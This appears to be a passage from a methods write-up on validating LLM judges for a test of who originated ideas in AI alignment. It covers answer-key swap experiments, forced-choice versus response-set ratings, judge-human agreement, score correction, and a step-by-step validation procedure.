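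An attribution test could add some protections that take little effort. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) shows annotators the model's output only after they have made a first judgement, which preserves a record of their independent view. The examiner can audit a random sample of the answers on which the model and the key agree, since comparing the two won't reveal mistakes they share. It also helps if the model used to challenge the key is not the one being scored, and ideally comes from a different developer.

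The examiner can also keep the corrections out of the challenger's score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* investigated results that disagreed with the reference test and reported the findings, but didn't recalculate the panel's accuracy. An attribution test could likewise report the model's score on the original key, list the challenges that the auditor accepted, and use the corrected key only for later models.

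## How well language model judges apply these rubrics

A corrected answer key helps only if the judge follows it. An LLM judge has to apply the key even when it contradicts what the judge learned in training, and decide borderline answers that the rubric doesn't settle. Some judges now follow a key closely, but they agree much less with people on borderline answers, partly because people disagree about those too.

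### Replacing the right answer with a wrong one

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow an answer key that they have reason to think is wrong. They took questions from four datasets and replaced the right answer in each key with a wrong one. The datasets were NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (mostly "who" questions), SciQ (science) and FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds). A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same dataset, so a goalkeeper might be replaced with someone who never played football. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer, such as a different goalkeeper.

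Each question then had two keys and two sentence-length answers, one matching each key. A judge that follows instructions should accept the answer that matches the key it was given and reject the other, regardless of which answer is true. Lee and colleagues tested 13 judges with OpenAI's SimpleQA grading prompt, which many attribution tests would probably borrow.

On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what coin-flipping would give. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The table shows how many percentage points five of the judges lost:

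| Judge | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | none |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | none |

Lee and colleagues conclude that all the judges are vulnerable. That seems too strong for GPT-5, which lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. Larger models weren't consistently better, but the reasoning versions of Qwen-3 lost less than the ordinary versions of the same size, so training a model to reason may help.

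On SciQ, prompting GPT-4o to reason reduced the loss due to plausible swaps from 22.0 to 17.8 points but increased the loss due to random swaps from 48.7 to 66.2. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one after a random swap, and in all of them the judge had used outside knowledge to overrule the key. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the key reduced the loss to 20.2 points for plausible swaps and 34.1 for random swaps.

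Developers have released much stronger models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. These may follow keys even better. An examiner can easily check by running the same swaps on the judge they plan to use.

### Why judges overrule the key

Lee and colleagues argue that judges fall back on their own knowledge. To test this, they asked each judge the questions without a key and kept the questions where its answer differed from the dataset's. They then used the judge's own answer as the swapped key. On NQ-Open, the loss of accuracy nearly disappeared, so the judges could apply a swapped key when they agreed with it.

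This supports the explanation, but on these questions the *original* key contradicted the judges' answers, and they still applied it about as well as a key that matched their answers. Perhaps they had been unsure, or recognised the right answer when they saw it. Judges therefore seem to overrule a key when they are confident it is wrong, not whenever they would have answered differently. This is mildly reassuring for obscure attributions, because few judges will be confident about them.

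Every judge lost more accuracy when Lee and colleagues put very well-known people into the keys than when they put in obscure ones. One key, for example, named Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man. A judge probably has enough information about Johnson to identify this as wrong, but may have none about an obscure actor. Judges also overruled keys more often on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly.

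For alignment history, these two effects may work against each other. Who first had an idea is a fact that doesn't change, which raises the risk. But a corrected key often replaces a well-known name with a less famous one, as when it credits Robert Miles with the word "corrigibility", and that should lower the risk.

The smaller losses on PopQA are also encouraging, since attribution questions usually ask "who". Lee and colleagues suggest that a "who" question still makes sense afterward because the swap replaces one person's name with another's. They didn't test this explanation separately, and GPT-4o still lost 27.1 points on PopQA with random swaps.

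### A key that corrects a popular mistake

Suppose a question asks who first applied activation patching to neural networks. The corrected key lists the 2020 work by Vig's and Geiger's groups, but the judge has learned the popular credit to Meng and colleagues. It could reject a model that answers "Vig", or accept one that answers "Meng". Plausible swaps are the closest test of this, and judges differ in which error they make:

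| Judge | Rejects an answer matching the new key (SciQ / PopQA) | Accepts the old answer (SciQ / PopQA) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.5% / 25.6% | 6.3% / 0.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.7% / 1.1% | 59.2% / 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.2% / 0.0% | 3.6% / 0.7% |

On 50 questions with corrected keys, a model that answered every question correctly would lose about 13 marks if the judge had GPT-4o's error rate on PopQA. A model that repeated the popular mistake every time would gain about 30 marks if the judge had Qwen's error rate on SciQ. Some of Qwen's errors come from general leniency, because it also accepted 30.6% of the wrong answers on SciQ with the original key.

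Real corrections should cause fewer errors than these swaps, in which Lee and colleagues replaced true answers with false ones. A corrected key contains the true answer, which a judge that has learned about the 2020 papers may recognise.

For simple names, an examiner can avoid the problem by using a string-matching program, which doesn't assess who deserves credit. The examiner can also give the judge the popular mistake along with the right answer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) used a judge prompt with separate fields for the correct answer and a known incorrect one. Listing Meng and colleagues in the second field would at least show the judge that the examiner had considered them. Lee and colleagues didn't test this remedy.

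Name swaps also don't test how the judge applies keys that record a dispute. If the judge has learned that Stuart Russell coined "AI alignment", it might pass answer C even when the key requires the model to report that the credit is unsettled. An examiner who uses such keys should include some when testing the judge.

### Borderline answers and forced choices

Suppose a question is only about who introduced activation addition, and the key lists Turner's group. An answer names the right people but adds a false venue and year. If the rubric doesn't cover false extra details, one expert could reasonably pass the answer and another fail it, and many experts would accept either mark.

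Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study how to validate judges on items like this. The usual method makes each rater choose one option, which is called forced choice, and treats the majority option as the truth. Their alternative is the response set, in which a rater picks every option that is reasonable. They separate three things that shape the ratings people give:

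$$O = F\,(E\,\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ gives the share of raters who would endorse each response set if they worked carefully, which is the true variation in their views. The matrix $E$ describes errors, such as overlooking a reasonable option. The matrix $F$ describes how raters pick one option when they think several are reasonable. The result, $O$, is the distribution of forced choices that the examiner sees.

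For answer A, suppose that 20% of experts would accept only a pass, 20% would accept only a fail, and 60% would accept either. A tenth of the last group carelessly overlooks one of the two options, half of them missing each. The response sets the examiner collects are then 23% pass only, 23% fail only and 54% either. If the experts who accept either mark choose "fail" two times out of three when forced, the examiner sees

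$$0.23 + 0.54 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.59$$

or 59% for a fail and 41% for a pass. This looks like a modest majority against A, although 77% of the experts considered a pass reasonable.

The forced choices can't show this, because the same 59–41 split would appear if no expert accepted both marks and 59% thought A had to fail. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the true variation from forced choices alone, even if raters make no errors, unless the task has an option for every possible response set. Adding "either mark is reasonable" to the form would therefore solve the problem here.

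### How the usual validation can pick the worse judge

Forced choices matter most when judges and experts break ties differently. Imagine 100 answers, 60 of them clear and 40 like answer A. Every expert would accept either mark on the 40, but the majority chooses "fail" when forced. The examiner has two judges to choose from:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear answers marked correctly | 54 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
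| Borderline answers passed | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Agreement with the experts' forced choices | 94% | 60% |
| Marks the experts consider reasonable | 94% | 100% |

The usual validation picks the strict judge, which makes six real mistakes, over the lenient one, which makes none.

The examiner still has to decide what a borderline answer should earn. Guerdan and colleagues pass an answer if the share of raters who include "pass" in their response sets meets a threshold. With 77% support, answer A passes at a threshold of 50% and fails at 80%. A simpler solution is to state in the rubric whether false extra details matter, which makes A a clear case.

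In the first version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues tested five judges on rating toxic comments and found that the usual validation could pick a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. The newest version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models and reports a gap of up to 31%. In an example on its code page, the best judge ranks only fourth under forced-choice ratings. These are the worst cases, and the tasks concern properties such as toxicity and relevance. The loss would probably be smaller on an attribution test with mostly settled questions.

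The first version also contains simulations that help with planning. Collecting three ratings for each item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change tested. But one rating per item did as well as three if the form had an option for every response set. Rater error mattered less than forced choice because it affects only the human ratings, and all the judges are compared with those same ratings. Errors still distort the scores, so careless raters may be adequate for choosing between judges but not for estimating how often a judge is wrong.

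A judge's single verdict can also hide how close a decision was. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that LLM judges often give the same text different scores on different runs. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the mean of a judge's probabilities over possible verdicts matched human preferences better than its single most likely verdict. If a judge gives answer A a 55% chance of passing, its most likely verdict is a pass, but the mean of 0.55 shows that the case is borderline. Taking the mean won't help if the judge has learned a popular mistake and is confident about it.

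### Agreement on clear and borderline answers

Ibrahim and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o agreed with human graders on questions with clear answers. They were studying whether training models to sound warmer made them less accurate, and used GPT-4o to mark answers on trivia, medicine and common misconceptions. Two of the researchers marked 235 responses themselves. They agreed with each other on 95.7% of them, while one agreed with GPT-4o on 90.2% and the other on 86.0%.

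Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, asked judges to make fuzzier decisions. They compared two methods of getting a model to describe a behaviour that fine-tuning had hidden in it. One judge decided whether each description matched the real behaviour. If it didn't, other judge prompts sorted it into categories, including "hallucinated" for a specific but wrong claim and "behavior-adjacent" for a partial match. Six raters checked samples of these labels: the first author, three volunteers and two AI models. The table compares agreement in the two studies, measured by kappa:

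| Decision | Between raters | Judge and raters |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? (Ibrahim and colleagues) | 0.92 | 0.81 and 0.73 |
| Does the description match? (Kutsyk and Zieliński) | 0.64 to 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Is a non-matching description hallucinated? (Kutsyk and Zieliński) | 0.45 | 0.38 |

The judges scored lower than the raters in every row, but agreement between the raters fell too. A kappa of 0.38 isn't far below the raters' agreement with one another, though it looks poor on its own. The exact gaps aren't comparable, because the figures come from different groups of raters and different versions of kappa. The 0.64 to 0.66 range, for example, covers only the first author and the two AI raters.

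Agreement was lowest, at 0.15, when a judge had to decide whether a correct description was broad or narrow. The marker has to make a similar decision about whether Answer B credits Li's group with one method or with the whole field.

The contrast between clear and borderline decisions is only suggestive, because the studies used different judges and materials, and neither separated clear items from borderline ones. The two LLM judges in Guey and colleagues' study showed a similar drop. They agreed much better on which inventors an answer named than on how settled it made the credit sound. Disagreements between experts, such as those in TASTE, also limit how well a judge can perform.

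Clear instructions can make borderline answers easy to grade. Ibrahim and colleagues told their judge to accept an answer if any part of it matched the correct one and to ignore verbosity. Answer A passes under that rule, with little room for dispute. The high agreement may be due as much to this rule as to the questions.

An overall kappa can also hide large differences between kinds of item. When Kutsyk and Zieliński's matching judge returned "yes", raters agreed in 25 of 28 votes for one hidden behaviour and in only 3 of 29 for another. An attribution test could have the same problem if its judge grades settled questions well but contested ones badly.

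Judges can also differ in which verdict is more reliable. This judge agreed with the human majority on 64% of its "yes" verdicts and 87% of its "no" verdicts, whereas VeriScore's "unsupported" labels were its less reliable ones. An examiner therefore has to measure the accuracy of each type of verdict separately.

### Marks that combine several decisions

A rubric for full attributions might ask the judge to check the person, the credit role, the venue and the year. If each decision is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all four will be right only 81% of the time. Under the product rule, one false rejection reduces a perfect answer's mark to zero, while under a weighted sum the answer loses only the marks for that field.

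Rules that require only one success have the reverse problem. If a model passes a question when the judge accepts any of its five attempts, a judge that wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers will pass a model whose attempts are all bad 23% of the time. Checking the judge's decisions one at a time would give 95% accuracy in both cases, so it wouldn't reveal the difference.

Kutsyk and Zieliński checked final labels for this reason. They sampled responses from every combination of behaviour, method and verdict, so that rare verdicts were well represented, and hid the judge's verdict and the method from the raters. They then used the raters' votes to correct the judge's totals. If the judge passes a share $j$ of all responses, the corrected share is

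$$\hat{j} = j\,q^{+} + (1-j)\,q^{-}$$

where $q^{+}$ is the share of the judge's passes that raters would also pass, and $q^{-}$ is the share of its fails that raters would pass.

Correcting the judge's scores against expert grades can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge passes 60% of model X's attributions and 55% of model Y's. Experts confirm 90% of X's passes and would pass 20% of its fails, which gives a corrected score of 62%. For Y, they confirm 95% of the passes and would pass 30% of the fails, which gives about 66%. Y is now ahead because the judge had failed more of its good answers.

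In Kutsyk and Zieliński's data, correction did not change the order of the two methods for six of the seven behaviours. For the seventh, it changed the judge's rate for their method from 3% to 40% and for the older method from 9% to 15%. Each estimate rests on about seven responses per verdict, so this reversal is weak evidence. When the judge marks 97% of responses "no", overturning one "no" in seven raises the corrected rate by about 14 points.

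The correction also weakened one of the main results. By the judges' labels, the older method hallucinated about twice as often as the new one (59% of responses against 29%). The older method still did worse after correction, but the ratio fell to 1.7 with all the raters' votes and to 1.3 with the volunteers' votes alone.

The validation does not cover some headline figures. A response counted as hallucinated only if one judge labeled it a non-match and another then labeled it hallucinated, but the correction covered only the second label. The main score also allowed five attempts per prompt, while the corrected rates describe single responses. An attribution test should apply the correction to the score it publishes.

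### A validation procedure for an attribution test

The sample sizes below are suggestions for a test with a few hundred questions and marks of full, partial or none.

1. **Write the combining rule first.** The rubric should state what happens to a missing co-author, a false venue and a correct name with an overstated role. Each of these that the rubric settles is one fewer borderline case.
2. **Test whether the judge follows the key.** Take 100 settled questions and replace each name in the key with a plausible wrong one. Run both keys with both answers, and report false rejections and false acceptances separately. Add every corrected key and some keys that record a dispute. Even with no errors in 100 trials, the true error rate could be as high as 3%.
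3. **Draw a balanced sample.** Sort the real answers into settled, multi-origin, contested and partly correct cases, then by the judge's mark. Twenty answers from each of the 12 groups gives 240, spread evenly over the models being compared. If two models are close, take more answers from each.
4. **Have three experts mark the sample independently.** They should see the key and its evidence, but not the judge's mark or the model's name, and should pick every mark they consider reasonable. Nobody should rate a claim about their own work. At two minutes an answer, this takes each expert eight hours.
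5. **Run the judge five times on each answer.** Use the final prompt, average the marks, and record how often they differ.
6. **Compare the final marks in two groups.** An answer is clear if all three experts pick the same single mark. For these, report kappa and the accuracy of each mark. For the rest, report how often the judge's mark is one that at least two experts consider reasonable. Compare each expert with the other two in the same way, to show how much agreement is achievable.
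7. **Correct the published scores.** Weight the experts' marks by how common each group is in the full test. Repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the 240 answers, and claim that one model beats another only if the order holds in at least 95% of them.
8. **Repeat the checks after changes.** A new judge or prompt needs the whole procedure, though the experts' marks can be reused if the rubric and key are the same. Each corrected entry in the key needs its own swap test.

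If a judge grades clear answers well enough but not borderline ones, the examiner can use it for settled questions and send experts the contested ones, along with any answer on which the five runs disagree.
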